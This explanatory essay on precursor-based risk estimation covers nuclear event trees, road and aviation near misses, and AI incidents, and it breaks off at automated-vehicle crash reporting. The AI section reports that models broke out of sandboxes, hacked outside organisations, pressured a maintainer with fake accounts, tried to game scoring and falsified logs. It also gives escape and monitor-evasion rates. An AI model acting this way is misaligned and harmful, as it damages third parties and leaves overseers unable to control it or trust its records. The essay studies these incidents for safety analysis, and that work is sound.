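The developer would have to replay 30 million messages for a 95% chance of seeing one serious failure. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations, as in importance sampling. The developer could also extrapolate from elicitation probabilities. Neither approach would help with a failure that depends on a tool the old model didn't have, because past conversations would give the new model little occasion to use it. The first evidence of such a failure would probably come from red-teaming or the first stage of the rollout.

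## Estimating accident risk from near misses

Replaying a sample of conversations can reveal misbehaviour that is common enough to appear in the sample. Many of the worst accidents are far rarer, but their precursors, in which only some of the steps towards an accident occur, are much more common. If engineers can estimate how likely the missing steps were to follow, they can learn about the accident rate without waiting for an accident.

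The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has made this calculation for American reactors since 1979. Road engineers instead extrapolate from near collisions, and aviation safety programs collect near-miss reports mainly to find hazards.

### The Accident Sequence Precursor programme

The first probabilistic risk assessment of a commercial nuclear plant appeared in 1975. Such an assessment divides a plant into its parts to identify which combinations of failures would cause an accident. In 1978, a review committee recommended applying the same analysis to real events as they occurred. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. Sattison (2004) recounts in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that the first analysts examined about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors.

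The programme tries to anticipate one kind of accident, core damage, which happens when the reactor's fuel loses its cooling. For each event, analysts use an event tree, which starts with an initiating event, such as the loss of outside electricity, and splits in two at each barrier, depending on whether the barrier works. Every path through the tree ends in either a safe reactor or core damage.

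The analysts treat the barriers that failed in the real event as failed and give the others their usual failure probabilities, even if those barriers worked during the event. They then add up the probabilities of all the paths to core damage to get the conditional core damage probability.

Suppose a reactor loses outside power. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start 1 time in 100. If both fail, a steam-driven pump can cool the reactor for a few hours, but the pump fails 5% of the time. Even if it works, there is a 10% chance that the crew won't restore power before its batteries run out. With these invented figures, the tree has four paths:

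| After the loss of outside power | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least one generator starts | 0.9999 | Safe |
| Both fail, the pump works, power returns in time | 0.0001 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.0000855 | Safe |
| Both fail, the pump works, power returns too late | 0.0001 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.0000095 | Core damage |
| Both fail, the pump fails | 0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.000005 | Core damage |

If outside power fails but nothing else does, the conditional core damage probability is 0.0000145, or about 1 in 69,000. If one generator also fails, only the other generator and the last two barriers remain, and the probability rises a hundredfold to 0.00145.

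Analysts also examine equipment that was broken when nobody needed it. Suppose one generator is out of order for three months and outside power never fails. If the plant loses outside power once every 50 years on average, there was a 0.5% chance of losing it during those months. The increase in core damage probability is therefore

0.005 × (0.00145 − 0.0000145) ≈ 0.000007.

### Thresholds and recent counts

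The NRC counts broken or degraded equipment as a precursor if it raised the probability of core damage by at least 1 in a million. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* calls a precursor important at 1 in 10,000 and significant at 1 in 1,000. The invented three-month fault would therefore be a precursor, and the loss of power with a failed generator would be a significant one.

For initiating events, the threshold depends on the plant. Analysts calculate the probability of core damage if that plant permanently lost two of its normal means of removing heat, and use that probability as the threshold if it is above one in a million. This keeps most routine shutdowns out of the count.

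*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) covers the 165 event reports that plants filed in 2024. Analysts screened out 141 and studied the other 24, nine of which were precursors. A tenth precursor came from an inspection finding.

The number of precursors doesn't always match the risk. In March 2024, a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caught fire and the reactor shut down. Analysts calculated a core damage probability of 6 in a million, which was below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million, so the event didn't count as a precursor. A loss of outside power at South Texas 1 in July did count, although its calculated probability was only 4 in a million. One faulty diesel generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania counted as two precursors, because the fault affected both reactors and the programme assesses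 each reactor separately.

From 2015 to 2024, the programme identified 74 precursors, the fewest in any ten-year period of its history. Two of them, both losses of outside power, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as each of the other 72. If the industry had had half as many of the other 72, the total risk would have fallen by less than a fifth on average.

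Hunter found no statistically significant increase in precursors over the decade and took this as a sign that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight remain effective. That is weak evidence about the events that matter most. Two important precursors in ten years are compatible with a true average of 0.2 to 7 per decade, so their rate could have changed a great deal without the test detecting it.

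### The hole at Davis-Besse

The best-known precursor of recent decades was corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which caused no accident and involved no initiating event. In February 2002, inspectors there found cracks in several of the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. Coolant had leaked from one of them, probably for six to eight years, and corroded a cavity in the steel around it. Over about 16.5 square inches, only the lid's stainless-steel lining still held in the reactor's high-pressure water.

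Two more faults came to light later that year. After a large leak, the emergency pumps would have had to draw water from a sump at the bottom of the containment building, and loose coatings and debris could have clogged the sump's screen. The high-pressure pumps could also have broken down if debris reached them.

The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) put the combined increase in core damage probability at 0.006 over one year, or about 1 in 170. That is six times the threshold for a significant precursor. Most of it came from one path through the tree. The analysts estimated a 3% chance that the lid would have caused a large leak during the year, a 20% chance that the sump would then have clogged, and an 80% chance that the crew would have been unable to recover. Multiplying these gives

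0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048.

The faults were far more dangerous together than separately. With normal pumps and a normal sump, the estimated risk from the damaged lid was somewhere above 1 in 10,000. The best estimates for the sump fault and the pump fault, each with an undamaged lid, were only a few in a million. The plant had reported the three faults separately, over more than a year. A programme that scored each report on its own would have missed most of the danger. NRC analysts now routinely search for faults that overlapped in time with the one they are studying.

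Nobody knew how fast the cavity had grown, so the analysts relied partly on experts' judgement. When they varied their assumptions about the sump, their estimate ranged from about half a percent to several percent. Every value in that range would have made Davis-Besse a significant precursor, so the classification is more reliable than the estimate.

### From precursors to an accident rate

The simplest way to estimate an accident rate is to add up the conditional probabilities of all the precursors and divide by the reactor-years of operation (one reactor running for one year). Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, explain the reasoning. The expected number of core damage accidents is

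Σ P(condition i occurs) × P(core damage | condition i),

summed over every condition that could start one. The record of real events replaces the first factor, because common conditions will appear in it often and rare ones seldom or never.

The first NRC report estimated 2.3 core damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years for 1969 to 1979. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was 0.16. The number of precursors per year had hardly changed, but the precursors were less dangerous, which Sattison attributes to more reliable systems, extra protection and weaker links between failures. He warns against inferring a longer trend from the programme's reports, because its selection rules and risk models kept changing.

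The sum can also count the same risk several times. Suppose a plant has two independent barriers, each of which fails 1 time in 100, and core damage follows if both fail. In a million initiating events, there will be about 100 accidents. Scoring every event by the usual method gives a much larger total:

| What happened | Number of events | Score for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both barriers failed | 100 | 1 | 100 |
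| One barrier failed | 19,800 | 0.01 | 198 |
| Neither failed | 980,100 | 0.0001 | 98 |
| All events | 1,000,000 | | 396 |

The total is four times too high. An event with one failed barrier gets a score because the other barrier might have failed too, but the cases where it did fail are already counted in the first row. For a barrier with a small failure probability p, the average score is p + (1 − p)p, or nearly 2p, instead of p. With n such barriers, the sum is too high by a factor of about 2^n. Thresholds remove part of the excess, but if the programme ignored the events in which nothing failed, the total would still be 298, about three times too high.

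*The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program* (Johnson and Rasmuson, 1996) also showed that the sum overestimates the accident rate, and proposed a Bayesian method that uses successes as well as failures. In the example, the analyst would use the whole record to estimate how often each barrier fails, about 1 time in 100, then run the tree once for each initiating event. That gives 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100, the correct answer.

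The size of the error in practice is hard to know. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compared the simple sum with three alternatives on American data from 1990 to 1993. The true rate is unknown, so the paper could compare the estimates only with one another. Bier and Yi (1995) avoided this problem in *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies* by using simulation, where the researcher chooses the true rate.

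The NRC gave Three Mile Island a conditional probability of 1 because core damage occurred. But the relief valve that stuck open might have closed, and the same initial fault would then have been a near miss. Wheatley and colleagues therefore argue that scoring the accident as 1 also overcounts. They roughly estimate that the American rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and perhaps as low as 1 in 100,000.

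### Missing paths and shared causes

Overcounting makes the estimate too high, but omissions make it too low, because a path that isn't in the tree adds nothing to the sum. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's risk models failed to capture 30% of the non-negligible precursors at American plants between 2000 and 2010. In some years, the programme also set aside many events because they were impractical to analyse. Its 1990 report identified 28 precursors and listed another 53 events that were potentially significant but had no score.

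Davis-Besse shows how wrong a tree can be before anyone discovers the fault. The standard model put the chance of sump failure at 1 in 20,000, while the later analysis put it at 1 in 5 after a large leak from the lid. The pump fault and the unsuitable coatings had existed since the plant started up, so for decades any calculation that used the standard figures would have made the plant look safer than it was.

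The usual reply is that precursors are one of the best ways to find such gaps. *The Accident Precursors Project* (National Academy of Engineering, 2004), the opening chapter of a volume edited by Phimister, Bier and Kunreuther, argues that a precursor can reveal an unknown way for a system to fail, which engineers can then add to the model. Sattison similarly treats a noteworthy event that doesn't fit the tree as a sign that the model may be inadequate. This is a good reason to collect precursors, but it doesn't correct the estimate made before the event. Finding a gap this way also requires somebody to report an event that the reporting rules may not have anticipated.

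Barriers that can fail from the same cause are another source of error. If the two generators in the invented tree came from the same factory and shared a maintenance crew, the failure of one would make us suspect the other. If the second generator fails 10% of the time when the first has failed, instead of 1%, the conditional core damage probability rises from 0.00145 to 0.0145. Davis-Besse had two separate trains of emergency cooling equipment, but both depended on the same sump.

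The National Academy of Engineering chapter notes that precursor data can test the assumption of independence. If two failures tend to occur together, events that involve both will appear more often than the model predicts. But the test takes many trials. In the example, both generators would fail together once in 1,000 demands instead of once in 10,000. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 joint tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one double failure.

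The chapter also defends splitting a rare accident into parts. Each part is easier to estimate, different experts can work on different parts, and errors may partly offset one another. This defence is strongest when engineers know the parts and how they connect, as they largely do for a reactor. The chapter's committee believed that precursor programmes often cost less than the accidents they prevent, but knew of no comprehensive study that had checked this.

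### Extrapolating from near collisions

Road engineers can directly measure how close two vehicles came to a crash. One measure is the time to collision, which the simulation studies also used. For vehicles whose paths cross, engineers often use post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and the other reaching it, with zero meaning contact.

To estimate the crash rate at a junction, engineers record the gaps, keep those below some threshold u, and use extreme value theory to extrapolate from the closest encounters to contact. In the simplest version, the chance that an encounter below the threshold ends in a crash is

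e^(−u/σ),

where σ is the average amount by which the gaps fall short of u. More general versions have another parameter for the shape of the tail.

Suppose a junction has 20 encounters a day with a gap below two seconds, and that they fall short of two seconds by 0.25 seconds on average. The chance of a crash per encounter is e^(−8), or about 1 in 3,000. With 7,300 such encounters a year, the forecast is 2.4 crashes a year. Small errors in σ change the result considerably:

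| Average shortfall, σ | Forecast crashes per year |
|---|---|
| 0.20 seconds | 0.3 |
| 0.25 seconds | 2.4 |
| 0.30 seconds | 9.3 |

One day of filming would give only 20 encounters, and the standard error of σ would be about 22%, enough to cover this whole range. After 20 days the standard error would fall to 5%, but the forecast would still be uncertain by about 40%, because the percentage error in the forecast is u/σ times the percentage error in σ, and u/σ is 8 here.

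In an early test of the method, Songchitruksa and Tarko forecast right-angle crashes at 12 junctions with traffic lights (*The Extreme Value Theory Approach to Safety Estimation*, 2006). At seven of them, the forecast fell within the confidence interval calculated from past crash counts. The estimates varied widely because the observation periods were short. The result is encouraging for a method that uses no crash data, but it isn't strong confirmation, because a junction with few recorded crashes has a wide confidence interval that even a poor forecast may fall within.

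Automated vehicles now collect this kind of data as they drive, using sensors that track their surroundings. Anis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, used Waymo sensor data from six sites in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. They fitted extreme value models to times to collision and let the risk depend on factors such as speed and acceleration. Unlike a fixed camera at one junction, a car can record encounters wherever it goes, but it captures only nearby traffic, and other drivers may behave differently around a robotaxi. Such estimates are also hard to check against crashes at only six sites, because a single site may go years without one.

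The extrapolation assumes that crashes are closer versions of near misses. Two drivers who see each other and pass with half a second to spare may have chosen that gap, with little chance of contact. A driver looking at a phone may hit another car without having had any near misses that week. If most crashes involve distracted drivers, the tail that engineers fit to attentive drivers' near misses could give the wrong crash rate, even with years of data.

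### Heinrich's ratio and human takeovers

A much older method multiplies by a fixed ratio instead of using a model. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Many safety managers took this to mean that reducing small accidents would reduce serious ones in proportion. According to Tamuz, engineers' long-standing assumption that only chance separates a near accident from an accident goes back to Heinrich.

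Reducing minor incidents can also reduce serious accidents when both share a cause. A worker who slips on an oily floor may be unhurt or may break a hip, and cleaning the floor prevents both. But counting cut fingers at a factory does little to help predict whether a tank will explode. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken improving personal injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

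Nuclear precursors don't follow a fixed ratio either. Sattison reports eight precursors with a conditional probability between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 in 1984, and 16 in 1985. Over the same period, the number between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 fell from 16 to eight. Someone who used the less severe events to forecast the more severe ones would have predicted a doubling instead of a halving.

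Developers of automated vehicles face a similar problem with disengagements, which occur when the test driver takes over from the software or the software hands control back. California required companies testing on its roads to report disengagements every year, and journalists used the figures to rank the companies. As mentioned earlier, Zhao and colleagues reject a falling disengagement rate as evidence of safety.

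Suppose drivers take over 100 times in 10,000 miles, and two of these takeovers prevent a crash. After an update, they take over 40 times in the same distance, but four of those takeovers prevent a crash. The disengagement rate has fallen by 60%, yet the car would now crash twice as often without its driver. Some of the fall may also come from drivers trusting the car more as it improves and intervening later. A company can lower its rate by testing on easier roads or telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

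Individual disengagements are still useful because an engineer can simulate what would have happened if the driver hadn't intervened and estimate the probability of a crash, much as NRC analysts do with an event tree. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the simulation predicts what the car and everyone around it would have done.

### How aviation collects near misses

Both counting and modelling depend on somebody reporting the event. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their approach instructions and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United crew told their airline, which warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's. The National Academy of Engineering chapter describes how the discovery of this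 earlier near miss led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates pilots, pays for it. Reporting is voluntary. Staff remove the names of people and airlines, so nobody can use a report to discipline the person who filed it. If a pilot reports a possible violation, the regulator can still take action but won't suspend the pilot's licence. The system excludes accidents and deliberate violations.

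These protections affect what analysts can learn from the reports. Tamuz found that some pilots send only a terse summary, apparently just to protect themselves, while others describe dangers that involve no violation and bring them no benefit. Because reporting is voluntary, changes in the number of reports don't reliably indicate changes in safety. If reports of runway near misses double, pilots may be having more of them, or an article about them may have prompted more pilots to report. Removing the airlines' names encourages competitors to take part but prevents analysts from tracing a hazard to one airline's procedures. Programmes run by individual airlines can trace such hazards and change the procedures.

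The system also receives more reports than it can handle. In the early 2000s, about 2,900 arrived each month, and staff could log only 15% to 20% of them. Its analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, look for serious hazards and for patterns among events that a single airline would see as isolated.

The nuclear programme can calculate rates partly because American plants must report specified events by law. The NRC has inspectors permanently on site, and the penalties for hiding something are severe. Sattison considers compliance "virtually absolute". Companies in most other industries have strong reasons not to report precursors. If a company records a precursor and fails to act on it, the record may be used against it in court after an accident, so some companies prefer to pass on such warnings orally.

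Automatic monitoring avoids some of these problems. Airlines routinely analyse flight data whether or not anyone has reported an incident, and hospital software can detect a prescription for a drug the patient is allergic to. But these systems mainly find dangers that somebody has already thought to look for, and if they raise too many alarms, people start to ignore the alarms.

### When people read a near miss as a success

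People can draw the wrong lesson from even a well-documented near miss. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008) and related work. In one experiment, students, NASA staff and contractors judged a fictional manager who had skipped checks before launching a spacecraft. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions of the story, but the outcomes differed. In the first, the mission went well. In the second, a design flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because the sun happened to be in the right position. In the third, the sun was in the wrong position and the spacecraft was lost. People rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the trouble-free mission, and lower after the loss.

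In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover when a severe storm was almost certain. They were told that such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. About three-quarters of those who also heard that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed chose to drive, compared with 13% of those who heard nothing about earlier storms.

It is sometimes rational to take comfort from survival. If the participants doubted the 40% figure, several safe trips were a reason to lower it. As the National Academy of Engineering chapter notes, a near miss is ambiguous because it shows both that something went wrong and that the system survived. The mistake is to give the survival too much weight. Cameras had recorded foam strikes on 65 of the 79 space shuttle missions with usable images. By the rule of three, even 65 strikes without a disaster would be compatible with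 an almost 5% chance that the next one would destroy the shuttle.

When barriers rarely fail, one failure is much stronger evidence than one success. Suppose an engineer thinks a type of generator is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1% or 10%. If one generator starts normally, the probability that the rate is 1% rises only from 50% to 52%. If it fails to start, the probability drops to 9%. If one generator fails and a second of the same type then starts and saves the plant, the engineer should still be about 90% sure that the failure rate is 10%.

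## Near misses involving frontier AI models

Nuclear analysts can score a near miss because they have agreed on the accident they want to prevent and have mapped most of the routes to it. AI developers had many near misses to study in 2026, but they had done neither.

### What would count as a precursor

Suppose we define the accident as an AI agent causing serious harm to people or organisations outside its task, without its operators' permission. An agent that tried to leave its sandbox and failed would then be a precursor, as would one that got out and did little damage. A broken barrier would count even if no agent exploited it, just as a faulty generator at a nuclear plant counts even if outside power never fails.

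Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. The nuclear programme's logic would count that mistake as a precursor in every run it affected, including runs in which Claude did nothing wrong.

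An analyst needs a sensible measure of exposure to turn such incidents into a rate. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. After finding a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, it scanned about 481 million and found no others as serious, which gives a rate of one in 120 million. The lower rate mostly reflects how much irrelevant material the wider search covered, including training environments and many tests unrelated to hacking. Its first stage flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access.

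The rate was far higher in the AI Security Institute's July 2026 tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, though UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found no real-world harm. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and run it without its cybersecurity safeguards, so the 21% rate applies to those conditions, not to Mythos 5 in general.

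Analysts also have to decide whether to count attacks on simulated targets. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. This is a good reason to count simulated attacks as evidence about whether an agent will try to attack real targets, even though nobody was in danger.

### An event tree for a restricted agent

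The initiating event in this tree is an agent meeting a restriction that stops it from finishing its task, such as a blocked website or a missing file. Three more things then have to go wrong before it can do harm unchecked: the agent tries to get around the restriction, the technical limits fail, and either monitoring misses the escape or people act on the warning too late. The probabilities here are invented:

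| Branch | Probability |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to get around the restriction | 1 in 100 |
| The technical limits fail | 1 in 1,000 |
| Monitoring misses it | 1 in 5 |
| Monitoring notices, but people act too late | 1 in 10 |

The probability that an agent gets out and nobody stops it in time is

0.01 × 0.001 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.0000028.

If agents meet such restrictions a million times a month, about three will escape and go unchecked. How much harm they do depends on what they can access and what they are trying to do. An agent looking for a missing spreadsheet will probably do less damage than one trying to disable whatever is blocking it.

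The developer can score near misses on this tree as NRC analysts do. An attempt that the technical limits stopped scores 0.00028, the probability that it would have gone unchecked if chance had decided whether those limits held. An escape that staff stopped in time scores 0.28, a thousand times as much. Even if the invented figures were wrong by a factor of ten, a developer with thousands of alerts could use the scores to decide which ones to investigate first.

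### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a specified software flaw. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and OpenAI published its own technical report.

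The initiating event was usually a task that the agent could not do. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The rest of the incident fits the tree as follows:

| Branch | What went wrong | What held or helped |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' own restraint | About 1,200 agents used a message board that they were not supposed to have, and about 700 joined the attack | Most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the board |
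| Technical limits | Agents got past their isolation in June, and again within two days of OpenAI's repairs on 6 July | A malicious change to Hugging Face's code never went live |
| Monitoring | OpenAI did not detect the attack while it was happening, from 11 to 13 July | An alert on 19 July about other activity led OpenAI to it |
| Human response | OpenAI stopped the tests a week after the attack | Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July |
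| Harm | Agents took credentials and copied four private code repositories | OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data |

Monitoring produced earlier warnings. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. The branch for human response therefore has to cover bad decisions as well as slow ones.

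The attack had lost most of its force before Hugging Face acted. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at once. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, but doesn't know what it was or why it did so. An analyst can't count this shutdown as a barrier that worked, because nobody intended it as one.

The agents' aims also limited the damage. They were mostly trying to find out how ExploitGym was scored, and METR found that they pursued the attack less partly because it wasn't revealing the scoring method. Agents with the same access and a different aim could have done much more harm.

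To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI deliberately ran the agents without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, the standing instructions that customers' agents receive, and the second model that reviews risky actions.

The two reports differ on how much the agents tampered with the evidence. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them apparently small trials. OpenAI, which supplied the transcripts, says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The disagreement matters because precursor analysis depends on those records. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the material, and could not rule out that the model had misled it.

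### Measured rates for the branches

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) measured some of these branches by giving Anthropic's models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help with the task. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced that rate by up to 96%.

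Reaching outside a sandbox is a different step from using the credentials or files found there. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that the newer model was less likely to escape in controlled tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. An analyst who used "a fifth to a third" for the first branch would get a number up to ten times as high as one who used 3.1%, so the tree has to specify whether that branch covers reaching outside or using what is there.

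The best monitoring figures come from an AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5.2 got past an actions-only monitor in 45% of its attempts. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, 凤凰网 reported. Mythos 5.2 therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). A newer model, which the institute calls DERWENT, escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, write that some properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they anticipated.

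After the break-in, OpenAI tested some of the missing barriers. In preliminary experiments, its production instructions and software cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym to less than 1% of the earlier level. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript that OpenAI checked. But the agents in those transcripts had no such reviewer, and if they had known about one, they might have acted differently and it might have caught less.

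There is hardly any data on whether people act in time. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning event and expects them to pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A company could measure how often it meets such targets by staging escapes without warning the people on call.

### Why the rates can't simply be multiplied

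Multiplying the 3.1% from Anthropic's test by the 45% from the institute's gives a rate of about 1.4% for Mythos 5.2 escaping and misusing what it finds, unnoticed. That rate applies only to tasks where the sandbox has a hole and there is something useful on the other side, and neither test measures how common such tasks are. The rate across all tasks would be about 1.4 cases per million if one real task in 10,000 is like that, and 140 per million if one in 100 is.

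The two percentages also describe different kinds of attempts. Anthropic's models had ordinary work to do and chose whether to escape, while the institute told the models it tested to escape. The monitor caught nearly all the complicated escapes, so its success rate in real use would depend on what share of escapes were complicated. The institute also tested a version of the model without its safeguards, and the model's awareness of being tested may have affected either result.

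Even when two barriers' failure rates come from the same real-world setting, multiplying them could give the wrong rate of double failures if the same runs tend to defeat both barriers. Suppose that in 1% of runs an agent is unusually persistent and has a 50% chance of defeating each barrier, while in the other 99% it has a 0.1% chance. Each barrier then fails in about 0.6% of runs, and multiplying the two rates gives 36 double failures per million runs. The true figure is about 2,500 per million, because most of each barrier's failures happen in the same 1% of runs.

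The tests are more useful for comparing models. If one model scores 39% on a test and its successor scores 3.1%, the newer model is probably much less inclined to misuse a hole in its sandbox, unless it is simply better at recognising the test.

### How agents differ from reactors

The NRC scores an event as 1 if the reactor's core was damaged. The score for the Hugging Face break-in is less clear because it depends on what counts as an accident. If unauthorised access to another organisation's systems is enough, the break-in and Anthropic's four incidents were all accidents. They were near misses if an accident requires lasting damage on a large scale. The definition determines which events an analyst counts and what probability they use the tree to estimate.

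The barriers also change too quickly to build up a long record of them. After its own incident, the AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests. By October it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs the tests, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes stricter controls and alerts that now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. These repairs were sensible, but the failure rates from before July now describe barriers that no longer exist. The agents change too, and a new version can cut a failure rate from 39% to 3.1%, which doesn't happen with equipment such as a diesel generator.

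A reactor event usually involves one reactor, or two that share equipment, while an AI developer may run thousands of copies of a model at once. In the invented tree, agents make 10,000 attempts a month and the technical limits fail in ten of them. If the first agent to succeed tells the others how, the limits may fail in most of the remaining attempts. Something similar happened in July, when the share of agents on the message board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one of them confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems.

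Unlike a valve, an agent can also adapt to a barrier. Some of OpenAI's agents risked failing their own tasks to find out how the scoring worked, so that others could use the information. The agents had worked out the answers to their tasks within hours, but believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. Much of what they did next, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get around this check. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and that the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks. An engineer who adds a barrier to this kind of system therefore can't assume that the probabilities on the tree's other branches will stay the same.

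### Proposals and objections

The Decoder reported that METR wants AI companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth. Investigators would ask what motives lay behind the behaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out the investigations or at least review them. The proposal resembles the nuclear programme's screening of event reports, but it is meant to explain each incident rather than estimate how often incidents will occur.

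OpenAI plans to define severity levels for warning signs and require a set response at each level. The signs include attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and attempts to get around another company's security. Agents had done the first two by the end of May. Under such a rule, whoever is on call would have less discretion over whether to continue, which might have made a difference on 27 June.

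Anthropic already makes its case in a form like an event tree, but with words instead of numbers. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment present across many situations and unknown to the company is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Near misses have affected these judgements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Words avoid false precision, but outsiders can't easily tell from them whether the incidents doubled the estimated risk or multiplied it by 100.

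OpenAI's own chronology weakens its claim that the break-in resulted from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which it lists as impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. Agents had been passing messages and getting around network limits since May, and METR notes that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards. This makes the incidents harder to dismiss as freak events that can't support general conclusions. As at Davis-Besse, the contributing factors had appeared separately before anyone considered them together. Precursor analysis exists largely to get people to make those connections earlier.

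A harder objection is that undetected near misses can't be counted. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies quickly locked down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with the models. If monitoring detects half of all escapes one year and a quarter the next, the recorded number will halve even if the actual number stays the same. Developers would have to measure the detection rate regularly and report it alongside the count.

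Outside investigators also depend on the companies' cooperation. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction. The NRC's analysts don't face that problem, because nuclear plants have to report to them by law.

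## Crash reporting for automated vehicles

Companies that run automated vehicles on American roads must also file reports by law, mostly about crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, introduced this requirement in 2021 with its Standing General Order. The reports describe real cars in real traffic, so they don't depend on a simulator or an event tree. But using them to compare the cars with human drivers requires several choices, some of which can reverse the result.

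### The Standing General Order

The order applies to companies that NHTSA names in it, including carmakers, equipment suppliers and robotaxi operators. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person watches the road. For either kind, a company has to report a crash only if its system was on at some point in the 30 seconds beforehand. Without that window, a crash would not count if the system handed control back a second before impact.

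NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets these deadlines:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
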